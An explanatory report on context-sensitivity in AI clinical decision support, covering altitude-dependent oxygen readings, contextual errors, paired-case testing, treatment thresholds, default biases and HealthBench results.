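# Context-sensitivity of general-purpose AI models in clinical decision support

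## General-purpose models in clinical decisions, and what counts as context

Clinicians and patients now put medical questions to general-purpose language models, the software behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The right answer to many of those questions depends on who is asking, who the patient is, where the care takes place and what anyone knows so far. In Nairobi, Kenya, for instance, AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% in a patient's notes as abnormal. That reading is ordinary in Nairobi, which lies about 1,800 metres above sea level. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) gives the error as an example of the tool misinterpreting a clinical measurement.

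Oxygen saturation, which a clip on the finger estimates, is the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Air pressure falls with height, so less oxygen reaches the blood even in healthy people. Gonzalez-Garcia, Torres-Duque and colleagues (2026), in *Differences in pulse oximetry saturation from sea level to high altitude*, measured 5,759 lifelong residents of nine Colombian towns, all aged 40 or over, and took the middle 90% of readings from those without respiratory disease as the normal range. Below 50 metres, that range ran from about 96% to 99%. In Medellín, at 1,495 metres, it began at 95% for people in their forties. In Bogotá, at 2,640 metres, the typical reading for the same age group was 94.2%. A reading of 95% is therefore low on the coast, just normal in Medellín and slightly better than average in Bogotá. The survey covered towns above and below Nairobi's height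 but none at it, and nobody under 40, so it doesn't quite settle what is normal in the Kenyan case. Most clinical thresholds for low oxygen come from sea-level populations, and a model trained on the general medical literature has probably learned those thresholds.

### The software and its uses

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large amount of text (pretraining), then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. A general-purpose model gets this training for many tasks at once. Some developers also train a model specifically on medical material, as Google did with MedGemma. Both kinds of model answer from the patterns they learned in training and the text in their input. If neither the clinic's staff nor its software includes the location in the input, the model has only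 the number 95 to work with.

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that models of both sorts do well on questions in the style of medical licensing exams. Such questions, though, supply every fact needed to answer them. The survey also sorts medical uses by how much the software may do, and two of its sample questions show when context matters. The answer to "What is MRI?" is much the same for everyone, but whether an MRI scan is appropriate depends on the patient. The second question belongs to decision support.

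Clinical decision support predates language models. ONC, the US federal office for health information technology, defines it on its page *Clinical Decision Support* as a digital tool that provides "timely and person-specific information", and lists alerts, reminders, order sets and diagnostic aids as examples. FDA, the US regulator of drugs and devices, acknowledges in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that people use the term broadly and in different ways. FDA exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device if the software meets four conditions. One is that the clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation, and so need not rely primarily on the software. In keeping with that condition, the term here means software that advises on a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician.

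General-purpose models are used in clinical decisions by three routes, which differ in how much information about the situation the model receives. One route is for a clinician to consult a chatbot, which has only the information the clinician thought to type. *When the answer will be there* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that about 952,000 US clinicians did this on one AI platform between January 2024 and June 2026.

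A tool built into the medical record gives the model more data. When a clinician in the Kenyan clinics pressed the AI Consult button, the software sent GPT-4o standing instructions and the visit's data, without the patient's identity. The model can misread the extra data, because clinical notes are full of local shorthand. In one record "FGC" meant "fair general condition", but the model expanded it to "female genital circumcision".

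Finally, a patient can ask a chatbot directly. The patient may not know which facts matter, and no clinician reviews the answer before the patient acts on it. ONC counts tools for patients as decision support, while the FDA's exemption covers only software for health professionals. A patient's chatbot is not clinical decision support under the narrower definition, but this report includes it because patients and clinicians ask the same models the same questions.

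### Four kinds of context

Context here means any fact about the person asking, the patient, the site or the time that can change which answer is right. Oxygen readings can illustrate all four kinds.

Context includes who is asking. If a father at sea level gets a reading of 88% from a home oximeter on his daughter's finger, the useful answer is that she needs medical care now. A doctor with the same child and the same reading needs to know how much oxygen to give and what causes to look for.

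**The patient.** By the ranges that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues report, an oxygen saturation of 93% in Medellín is below the normal range for a healthy 45-year-old but within it for a healthy 75-year-old. Besides age, the patient's context includes other illnesses, other medicines, pregnancy and the patient's own wishes.

Context includes facts about the site, such as its altitude and the tests and drugs available there. Agweyu and colleagues found that when AI Consult's advice was inappropriate, it had often suggested a test the clinic could not run or a drug that was not on the local list.

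Context includes when a measurement was taken. *Oxygen saturation ranges for healthy newborns within 24 hours at 1800 m* (Morgan, Maina and colleagues, 2017) reports measurements from 555 well babies at a Nairobi maternity hospital. In the first day of life, the normal range for babies born at term was 89% to 97%. Earlier evidence cited in the paper puts the expected level after the first day at 92% or more. A reading of 90% is therefore unremarkable in a term baby at twelve hours, but a reason to check again at two days.

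The four kinds of context overlap. *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) divides context differently, by specialty, population, task, available data and local practice. Available data could fall under two of the four kinds used here, since a pending blood result is a fact about the moment and the lack of a laboratory is a fact about the site. How a fact is classified matters less than whether it changes the right answer.

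### Contextual error

The failure in Nairobi was a contextual error, a term that also predates the software. *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care* (Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver, 2010) defines it as a poor plan of care that results from inattention to the patient's circumstances, such as money, behaviour or access to care. In the study, actors posing as patients visited physicians unannounced. The physicians produced error-free plans in 73% of the uncomplicated visits and in 22% of those where the patient's circumstances should have altered the plan. When there was also a biomedical complication, the figure was 9%, so the human standard for judging a model is not very high.

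Li and colleagues apply the term to AI and widen it to cover the user and the institution as well as the patient's own life. They write that an output can look appropriate based on the medical record and still be flawed because context is missing or misunderstood. They name two common causes. A model may be trained on data from one hospital, region or population and then used in another, or it may be trained on general literature and test questions that leave out the complications of real care. Their perspective article argues for a direction of research and does not measure how often each cause occurs.

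A contextual error is an answer that looks plausible but is wrong in the case at hand because a decisive fact about the situation was missing or misread. A rough way to tell it from a plain medical mistake is to ask whether the same answer would have been right somewhere else. For example, flagging an oxygen saturation of 95% would seem reasonable at sea level. Such errors are hard to catch because a reviewer who does not have the local fact in mind will see nothing odd.

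### Under-response and over-response

A model can mishandle context in two ways. Under-response is when its answer stays the same even though the situation changes the right answer. Over-response is when its answer changes with a detail that should make no difference.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, describe a clear case of under-response involving tramadol, an opioid painkiller. A prescribing rule lowers the dose for older adults whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 millilitres a minute. The test patient was 73 with a clearance of 52, so the rule did not apply to him. The answer from Lingshu-32B, a medical model, included the clearance of 52 and correctly concluded that none of the listed drugs needed a lower dose. But its last lines cited a general concern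 about tramadol and weak kidneys and chose the dose reduction.

General-purpose models also do better when a patient detail makes a drug warning apply than when it makes the warning no longer apply. Across the 28 models that Hou and colleagues tested, general and medical together, average accuracy was 57.7% in the first kind of case and 37.1% in the second. The models mentioned the changed detail in 85.6% of their wrong answers to the second kind. A model can evidently repeat a fact correctly and still ignore it in its answer, so including the fact in the input does not ensure that the model will use it.

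The evidence for over-response comes from rewording. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares models' triage advice on plain and rewritten versions of the same case, and one of its analyses keeps only the cases where most clinicians gave the same verdict on both. On one set of questions, colourful language still cut the accuracy of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, from 78.5% to 67.1%. At least one answer in nine must have changed for no clinical reason. The true share is probably higher, because some answers will have changed from wrong to right, offsetting some of the changes from right to wrong. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites earlier work in which reordering the information alone changed clinical models' performance by 5% to 18%.

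Both of these faults are unsafe. A model that never varies its answer is predictable, and a hospital could check that answer once, but the check holds only for the setting where it was done. In Nairobi, where the altitude changes what is normal, the same answer would label healthy people as ill. A model that varies with everything would adjust for the altitude, but it would also change its advice according to how a patient phrases things. Two people with the same illness would then get different advice, and the clinician could not learn when to trust the model.

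No one can list in advance which details will matter, so the model has to work out which facts are relevant in each case. A patient's sex is usually irrelevant to a sprained ankle, but it is decisive when the complaint is pain in the lower right abdomen, because a woman of childbearing age needs a pregnancy test. AI Consult missed this need in a 28-year-old woman.

### The paired-case test

Since the faults are opposites, a test has to look for both. The usual method is to give a model two versions of a case that differ in one detail and compare the answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) borrowed this idea from software engineering to test language software in general. It distinguishes invariance tests, in which the answer should stay the same, from directional expectation tests, in which it should change in a specified way.

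Changing only one detail of a case is harder than it sounds. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retells 1,000 examination cases in different patients' voices. The retellings in more distinctive voices were 2.2 to 2.6 times as long as the clinical version, and most also gained some relevant detail, such as a home remedy. If a model does worse on them, the cause could be the voice, the length or the added detail.

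Someone must also decide, from a written guideline or from clinicians' judgement, whether the right answer changes between versions of a case. Clinicians' judgement is not always stable. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, their majority verdict changed in roughly 9% to 27% of cases after rewrites of tone or gender, so those cases had to be excluded from the analysis. The model should then see each version separately, with no hint that the other exists.

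Two rates come out of such a test:

- **Under-response rate:** of the pairs in which the answer should change, the share in which it does not.
- **Over-response rate:** of the pairs in which the answer should not change, the share in which it does.

Suppose a hospital writes 200 pairs. In 120 of them, the changed detail matters, such as when kidney function crosses a dosing threshold. In the other 80, only the patient's phrasing differs, which does not matter. The model under test keeps its answer in 36 of the 120 and changes it in 12 of the 80. The table compares it with the two extreme models.

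| Model (invented counts) | Should change, did not | Under-response rate | Should not change, did | Over-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never varies | 120 of 120 | 100% | 0 of 80 | 0% |
| Varies with everything | 0 of 120 | 0% | 80 of 80 | 100% |
| Model under test | 36 of 120 | 30% | 12 of 80 | 15% |

Each rate, used alone, gives one of the useless models a perfect score. Adding the two failure counts is also misleading, because the total depends on how many pairs of each kind the hospital wrote. The model under test fails 48 of the 200 pairs (24%), while the model that never varies fails 120 (60%). If the hospital had written 20 pairs that matter and 180 that do not, the model under test would fail 33 pairs (16.5%) at the same rates, while the model that never varies would fail only 20 (10%).

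Part of the over-response rate is due to chance, because many models give slightly different answers when they are given the same text again. Evaluators can estimate how much by running some cases twice without changes. If the answer changes in 5% of these repeats, about 5 of the 15 percentage points in the table are due to chance.

Neither rate shows whether a changed answer is correct. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 5,383 pairs of diagnostic cases, in which altered evidence changes the correct diagnosis to a competing one. It counts only the pairs whose original case the model got right, and measures how often the model repeats the old diagnosis on the altered case. GPT-5, by now an older model, did so in 51.9% of these pairs. The paper's other results imply that it gave the correct new diagnosis in about 29% and a third, wrong one in the remaining 19%. A count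 of changed answers would have treated that last group as successes. The researchers chose hard cases, in which two diseases were almost equally probable to begin with, so the 51.9% doesn't estimate how often a model would err in an ordinary clinic.

These benchmarks also include the deciding fact in the case. In Nairobi, the model may never have received the altitude in any form. A paired test will expose this kind of gap only if its author varies the location, or omits it and checks whether the model's output includes a question about it.

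## Why one default answer cannot be right in every setting

A model that receives no facts about the setting still gives an answer, and this default suits some settings better than others. How well it fits depends on how common the disease is among the clinic's patients and how the treatment's harms there compare with its benefits, which users rarely state. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, shows that a change in either can reverse the right action even when the patient's findings stay the same.

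### What a positive test means at two sites

Take a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. A clinician holding a positive result wants a different figure, the probability that this patient has the disease. Bayes' rule gives it:

probability of disease = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

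Prevalence here is the share of similar patients at the site who have the disease. Suppose it is 30% at one site. Of 1,000 patients, 300 have the disease and 270 of those test positive, as do 70 of the 700 without it. A patient who tests positive therefore has a 270 in 340 chance of having the disease, or about 79%.

At a second site, the prevalence is 1%. Ten patients in 1,000 have the disease and nine of them test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 others. A patient who tests positive there has a 9 in 108, or about 8%, chance of having the disease, even though the test is just as accurate.

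### The treatment threshold

Whether 8% is enough to justify treatment depends on the stakes. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a rule for this, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out its derivation. Let the benefit be how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it. Let the harm be how much worse off a patient without the disease is for having had the treatment. If the probability of disease is p, treatment gains p × benefit on average and costs (1 − p) × harm. The two are equal at the treatment threshold, and above it the clinician should treat:

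treatment threshold = harm / (harm + benefit)

If the ratio of harm to benefit is 1 to 4, the treatment threshold is 1/5, or a 20% chance of having the disease. A patient who tests positive has a 79% chance at the first site and an 8% chance at the second, so only the first site should treat.

That rule assumes that no further test is available. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds two more thresholds. The clinician should neither test nor treat below the lower one, and should treat without testing above the upper one. If the test in this example has no cost or risk of its own, these thresholds are about 3% and 69%. A patient at 8% is between them, so the second site should look for another, independent test before treating the patient or sending them home.

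The threshold can also change while the probability stays the same. Suppose a patient has a 30% probability of disease and the hospital next door offers the treatment. The treatment does 1 unit of harm to every patient and gives a sick patient 5 units of benefit, or 4 after subtracting the harm. The threshold is 20%, so the patient should have it. Now suppose the nearest treatment is a day's journey away, which adds 1.5 units of harm for every patient through risk, delay and expense. The harm rises to 2.5 and the net benefit falls to 2.5, so the threshold rises to 50%. Treating 100 such patients gains 50 units overall if the hospital is next door (30 × 4 − 70 × 1) but loses 100 if they have to make the journey (30 × 2.5 − 70 × 2.5).

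| Situation (invented numbers) | Probability of disease | Harm to benefit | Threshold | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test, prevalence 30% | 79% | 1 to 4 | 20% | Treat |
| Positive test, prevalence 1% | 8% | 1 to 4 | 20% | Do not treat on this result |
| Treatment next door | 30% | 1 to 4 | 20% | Treat |
| Treatment a day's journey away | 30% | 1 to 1 | 50% | Do not transfer yet |

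The threshold also depends on the patient's values. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' version, it rises in proportion to how much the patient minds the treatment's harms. A patient who minds them twice as much as was assumed in calculating the 20% threshold has a threshold of 40%, and could reasonably refuse treatment that a patient with a 20% threshold would accept.

Djulbegovic and colleagues note that clinicians have not used the rule widely, partly because its thresholds looked implausibly far from the ones they act on. The rule also fails when the disease is defined by the event that treatment should prevent, as with a recurrent blood clot, because the calculation then counts the same event twice. Few clinics could put exact figures on harm and benefit. But the argument against a single default requires only that the case for treating is weaker when the disease is rarer or the treatment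 is more harmful.

### Every model has a default threshold

A model that makes recommendations uses some threshold, whether or not anyone chose it. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) points out that a model which answers a yes-or-no question with the likelier word has an implicit threshold of 50%. If the model's probabilities were accurate, that threshold would suit a decision in which a missed case and a false alarm were equally bad. Screening programmes usually accept more false alarms to avoid missing disease, while a test that confirms a diagnosis before surgery may need to limit false alarms, even if it misses more cases.

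Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested four older models on the records of 768 women, some of whom went on to develop diabetes. When the models were not told whether a missed case or a false alarm was worse, all four leaned towards calling the risk high, but to different degrees. Qwen-2.5-7B flagged 98% of the women who developed diabetes and 72% of those who did not, while Llama-3.1-8B flagged 88% and 51%. A clinic that switched from Qwen to Llama would therefore flag fewer women in both groups, even if it had never discussed changing its screening policy.

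Newer models differ in the same way. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, on written emergency cases. The service had caught only about 48% of the clear emergencies, while sending about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. The researchers asked several models how likely each patient was to need emergency care and, separately, what the patient should do. From the answers, they worked out how much more weight each model gave to avoiding a missed emergency than to avoiding an unnecessary visit.

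All the models ranked the cases well, scoring 0.95 to 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their default advice still differed, and the weight it implied for a missed emergency ranged from moderate to strong across all the cases. Yamin and colleagues argue that much of ChatGPT Health's failure was a matter of priorities rather than medical knowledge. Their evidence is that when they told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half.

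Unnecessary referrals did not rise, however, as they should have if the instruction had only lowered the threshold for referral. The default advice must also have been inconsistent with the model's own probability estimates, and the paper acknowledges such a gap. The researchers could not rerun ChatGPT Health itself because the version originally tested is no longer available.

A hospital that wants to know a model's default has to measure it on cases, because asking the model what its priorities are does not help much. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to state how they weighed missed diagnoses, false alarms and referrals to someone else. The weights that GPT-5 stated at its lowest reasoning setting predicted 24% of its decisions, while weights inferred from its behaviour predicted 82%.

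### Where the defaults come from

One likely source is the pretraining text. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers draw on, was 42% English in a late-2025 release, with Russian next at 6%. In a filtered version of the archive, an estimated 51% of the content sat on servers in the United States and 3% on servers in India. A server may be in a different country from the author, and these figures cover all subjects, not just medicine. *Alignment Debt* (2025) adds that developers of recent commercial models have not disclosed what their training data contains, so the make-up of the medical text behind any current model is largely a guess.

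The claim that skewed training text leads to skewed advice is also partly conjecture. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) says only that models trained mostly on American medical text "may default to US conventions". It also points out that a model without retrieval can repeat guidance that has since changed, so a default answer can be outdated as well as unsuited to the setting.

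*Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) provides some experimental support. Wong described a two-week headache with blurred vision to Gemini 3.5 Flash, in English and without a location, and the model recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs. Saying that the patient was in the United States raised this to 40%, a difference that could be due to chance with 30 runs each. Placing the patient in Tokyo lowered it to 7%, and in Mumbai to zero. The model seems to treat an English speaker as an American unless told otherwise. But when Wong wrote the prompt in six languages, each time specifying the United States, the rates ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese, so an assumed country can't be the whole explanation. These results cover one set of symptoms and one model.

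The second likely source is the training that follows pretraining. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second program called a reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when raters' choices depend on hidden context, meaning something the reward model isn't given. They proved that the standard method then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, voters prefer it to the others.

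In a medical example with invented numbers, 80% of raters live near a hospital and mildly prefer "go to the emergency department" to "start treatment at your local clinic". The other 20% live a day's travel away and strongly prefer the clinic answer. If the data does not include where raters live, the hospital answer wins four comparisons in five and gets the higher score. If each nearby rater gains 1 unit from the hospital answer and each remote rater loses 10, the average loss is 1.2 units per person (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2). The hospital answer still wins, because a comparison records which answer a rater preferred but not how much the rater gains or loses.

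An answer can also win because few people object to it. Suppose 40% of raters want the hospital answer most and the clinic answer least, another 40% want the reverse, and both groups rank "see a doctor soon" in the middle. The remaining 20% rank it first. The middle answer then beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons and wins, although only 20% of raters wanted it most. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes in general terms how the method favours consensus and can smooth away rare but important preferences.

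The theorem is certain, but it assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs of answers. It also applies only to context missing from the reward model's input. If the patient's message mentions the day's journey, training can in principle reward a different answer. None of these papers traces a clinical default in a commercial model back to its raters.

Scoring guides could have a similar effect. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes a chatbot that advised Indian women on reproductive health and was tested on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of graded health conversations. It lost marks because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States and its breastfeeding advice left out American federal law. If a developer trained a model to score well under such a guide, the model would learn to give American answers. It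 is not publicly known whether any developer has done this.

A model's default answer also depends on more than its training. Yamin, Kelly and their co-authors found that one model's default shifted when they changed how long it reasoned before answering, a setting that whoever deploys the model can choose.

### Is the fault in how models adjust?

In a 2025 preprint, Li and colleagues give a more general explanation, tracing contextual errors to a single limitation, that models struggle to adjust their behaviour during use as the context of care changes. The two contributing causes they name are both in the training data. No developer can train on every combination of specialty, population and workflow, so a model will keep encountering situations it hasn't seen and has to adjust to them on the spot.

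*Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts* (2026) finds the existing ways of adjusting a model too limited. The quality of a prompt depends on the expertise and spare time of the person who writes it. Retrieval needs good documents about the setting, which are hardest to find for poor regions and less common languages. Further training needs carefully prepared local data. The paper proposes context switching, in which the model would adjust its own reasoning without retraining. The version that *Nature Medicine* published in February has a milder abstract, which says that the existing methods "can scale poorly and risk contextual errors".

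The article is a perspective, so its evidence comes from other people's studies and a few imagined cases. One of those cases suggests that some contextual errors come from missing information rather than a failure to adjust. A patient with severe symptoms has not followed up a referral to a cancer specialist. Reminding the patient to book an appointment is the contextual error, because the patient may live far from the clinic or have no childcare. If nobody has recorded these facts, a model cannot adjust to them, however well it adjusts to the information it has. The altitude in Nairobi may also be missing from the record. Better adjustment would help in such cases only if it included noticing that information was missing and asking for it.

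A model that lacks a fact needs a different fix from one that fails to adjust its answer to the facts it has. Supplying the missing fact and seeing whether the answer improves can often distinguish the two problems. Liu and colleagues told four models, in three different wordings, how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other. The answers shifted in the right direction for both kinds of mistake in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording. Yet the researchers could read both the patient's risk and which mistake was worse from the models' internal activity, so the models had registered the information but failed to use it properly. This result fits Li and colleagues' account well.

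The stronger models in the emergency study fit Li and colleagues' explanation less well. GPT-5.4 followed the stated priorities closely even with minimal reasoning, and Claude Fable 5 moved in the right direction but not as far as instructed. For models like these, much of the problem in triage is that nobody has stated the priorities. Poor adjustment is still a problem, since Hou and colleagues found that models can repeat a detail about a patient and then ignore it. It is a real cause of contextual errors, but Li and colleagues are probably wrong to treat it as the root of them all.

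### The case for uniform answers

Some people have good reasons to prefer a model that gives the same answer everywhere. For decades, medicine has tried to reduce arbitrary differences between doctors, largely by writing guidelines. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* describes published summaries of those guidelines as a shared baseline from which clinicians often have sound reasons to depart. A model that stuck to the baseline would at least spare patients the arbitrary preferences of the doctor on duty.

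Equal treatment is another reason. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test for Chinese medical models, checks whether recommendations are equally good, safe and consistent for users of different races, languages and incomes. Li and colleagues also treat it as a contextual error when similar patients get different scores because of where they live or who they are, without a clinical justification. A model may also adapt badly. *Does Country Matter?* (Munira and Kabir, 2026) found that changing only the country in a kidney-disease prompt altered some diagnoses, in a pattern that did not follow known differences in disease or health care.

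Uniform answers are also easier to audit. If ten yes-or-no facts about a site can each change the advice, there are 1,024 combinations to check, and no hospital will check them all.

These reasons support applying the same rule everywhere more than they support giving the same answer. The two sites in the worked example used the same formula and threshold but reached different decisions because their patients differed. Treating everyone who tested positive at either site would have looked consistent, but eleven of every twelve people treated at the second site would not have had the disease. *ClinConsensus* calls for both a shared rule and answers that fit the setting, since its checklist includes respecting a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood and covering diseases common in poor regions.

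In *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, argues that a model based on biology should work the same way for everyone. A model that predicts something about how hospitals run, such as readmissions, should not be expected to work the same way in Palo Alto and Mumbai. He adds that vendors have a financial motive to build one model and sell it many times. His distinction between biological and operational models is useful, but oxygen saturation doesn't fit it neatly. The reading is purely biological, yet its meaning changes with altitude, so a universal rule works only if altitude is one of its inputs.

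A uniform answer also favors one side of a contested question. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians and 12 models 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. When asked repeatedly, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas. Most models' priorities fell within the range of the physicians' own. Even so, if one model were used everywhere, every patient would get the same answers to contested questions, whereas patients can now ask a second doctor, who may disagree with the first.

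The strongest objection to local adjustment is that it may be unfair. In the transfer example, two patients with the same 30% probability get different advice because one lives far from a hospital. Staying put is the better choice for that patient because of the journey. But if the model advises against treatment without giving this reason, a health service that sees thousands of such answers could conclude that remote patients need less care. The advice should therefore say that the patient would qualify for treatment if the hospital were closer. An auditor could then check the rule and the local facts separately, without testing every combination, and the health ministry would have a record of the care that patients miss because of distance.

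## Choosing whether to answer, ask, refer or refuse

A model that lacks a decisive fact can still respond well if it chooses correctly between answering at once, asking for the fact, referring the person to a clinician and refusing. A reply can be accurate and still be the wrong type. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o what to do if a child swallows a penny. It advised staying calm, watching the child for symptoms and calling a paediatrician, which is reasonable for a penny. But a parent who did not see the child swallow the object may be wrong about what it was. It could have been a button battery, which doctors need to remove urgently, and GPT-4o did not check for that.

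### When each response is right

A model should answer at once if no missing fact would change the answer or if someone has to act immediately. TechRound, a technology news site, describes a sample conversation from OpenAI's HealthBench in which the user has found a neighbour on the floor, breathing but unresponsive. A good reply leaves questions about the neighbour's medical history for later and tells the user to call the emergency number, open the airway, put the neighbour in the recovery position and be ready to start CPR.

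Whether to ask or refer depends on whether the user can supply the missing fact. *ClinAlign* (2026), a paper on training medical models from clinicians' preferences, separates uncertainty that a conversation can reduce from uncertainty that only an examination, measurement or test can. A parent can say how old a feverish baby is, but not whether the baby has meningitis. When conversation can't resolve the uncertainty, *ClinAlign* calls for the model to defer by stating its limits, avoiding a definite diagnosis or dose, and naming the right clinician or test and the signs that make it urgent.

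Refusal is for requests where the information itself could help someone do harm. If a fact about the patient is missing, the model could ask for it or refer the patient to someone who can find out, so the gap is not a reason to refuse. A single reply can also combine types of response, and it often makes sense to say "Take him to hospital now" and ask "What did he swallow?" together.

### What a uniform habit costs

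Suppose 1,000 parents write that their child has swallowed a penny, but 20 of the children have swallowed a button battery. For simplicity, assume that a child with a coin can stay at home and a child with a battery must go to hospital. A model could ask whether anyone saw the object. Suppose 150 parents are unsure, including the parents of 19 of the 20 children with batteries.

| Habit (invented counts) | Children who go to hospital | Batteries missed |
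|---|---|---|
| Tell everyone to watch the child at home | 0 | 20 |
| Add the same general warning to every answer | 100 | 18 |
| Send everyone to hospital | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ask, then send the children of unsure parents | 150 | 1 |

The row for the general warning assumes that it prompts one parent in ten to go, whatever the child swallowed. A warning that comes with every answer doesn't help parents tell whether it applies to them. A specific warning ("go now if nobody saw the object") could work almost as well as asking a question, because it tells the parent which fact matters.

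Sending everyone to hospital finds all the batteries but causes 980 needless trips. Those trips are hardest on families who live far away, and parents who get the same advice about every complaint may stop following it.

A model should ask a question when a plausible reply would change its advice, which depends on the treatment threshold. Before the model asks the parent, each child has a 2% chance of having swallowed a battery. Afterwards, the chance is about 13% if the parent is unsure (19 in 150) and about 0.12% if the parent is sure (1 in 850). If the threshold for going to hospital is 5%, the reply changes the decision. If a missed battery is so harmful that the threshold is 0.1%, every child should go and the question only causes delay.

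When a model asks a question, some people will close the chat without replying, so it is safer to include provisional advice with the question.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to produce 5,000 conversations in 49 languages, covering 26 medical specialties. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing what a good reply should or should not contain. The rubrics include about 48,000 criteria in total.

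The model under test writes one reply to the user's last message. Another model, GPT-4.1, then checks the reply against each criterion, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). Some criteria carry negative points, so if the positive criteria add up to 20 points, a reply that earns 14 and loses 4 for a harmful statement scores 50%. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

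*Health-SCORE* (2026) lists the benchmark's seven themes. Three test the choice of response: context seeking, responding under uncertainty (which includes hedging when the facts are unclear) and emergency referrals. The other four are global health, health data tasks, response depth and communication suited to the user's expertise.

In HealthBench's emergency theme, the right response often depends on a missing fact. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) counts 482 conversations in this theme. In 453 of them, most physicians chose the same category. They called 139 of these emergencies, 134 non-emergencies and 180 (40%) conditional, meaning that the urgency depended on something the user had not mentioned. A model that sent everyone to emergency care would be right in 31% of the 453. In conditional cases, HealthBench accepts either a question about the missing fact or an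 outline of what to do in each situation.

Early HealthBench scores varied widely. The Decoder reports that o3, then OpenAI's best model on the test, scored 60%, xAI's Grok 3 scored 54% and Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 52%. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 32%. HealthDay's *OpenAI releases HealthBench dataset to test AI in health care* reports that experts found models weak on context awareness and completeness.

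OpenAI also published error rates for two themes on HealthBench Consensus, a version limited to criteria that many physicians endorsed. In urgent situations, the error rate was 20.6% for GPT-4o, 3.4% for o3 and 0.4% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. For failures to adjust to the user's part of the world, the rates were 13.7%, 6.2% and 0.0%. These models are now old, but the figures show how quickly OpenAI reduced errors on its own test.

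Overall scores have hardly risen since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, released in September, scored 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench, 36.6 on a subset of especially hard conversations and 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus. OpenAI believes the main benchmark is approaching a noise ceiling, the point where differences between the best models are mostly measurement error. It now recommends HealthBench Professional, a newer test built around clinicians' requests.

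The card's scores include a correction for length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. On the main benchmark, a reply loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains 2.99 for every 500 below. GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra before the correction (58.4 to 56.9), but its replies were about 550 characters longer on average, and it scores lower after the correction (56.5 to 58.3). A developer that trained on uncorrected scores could therefore end up with a model that adds every possible warning to every answer.

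The card does not break its totals down by theme, but *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) does so for AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. On the accuracy and completeness criteria alone, the Overviews scored 62.0% on emergency referrals, 47.1% on responding under uncertainty and 35.2% on context seeking. Among answers whose rubric listed inaccurate or harmful content to avoid, 13.0% of those on emergency referrals and 27.5% of those on uncertainty included some. Because the Overviews are search summaries, these scores are not a good guide to how chatbots do on the same themes.

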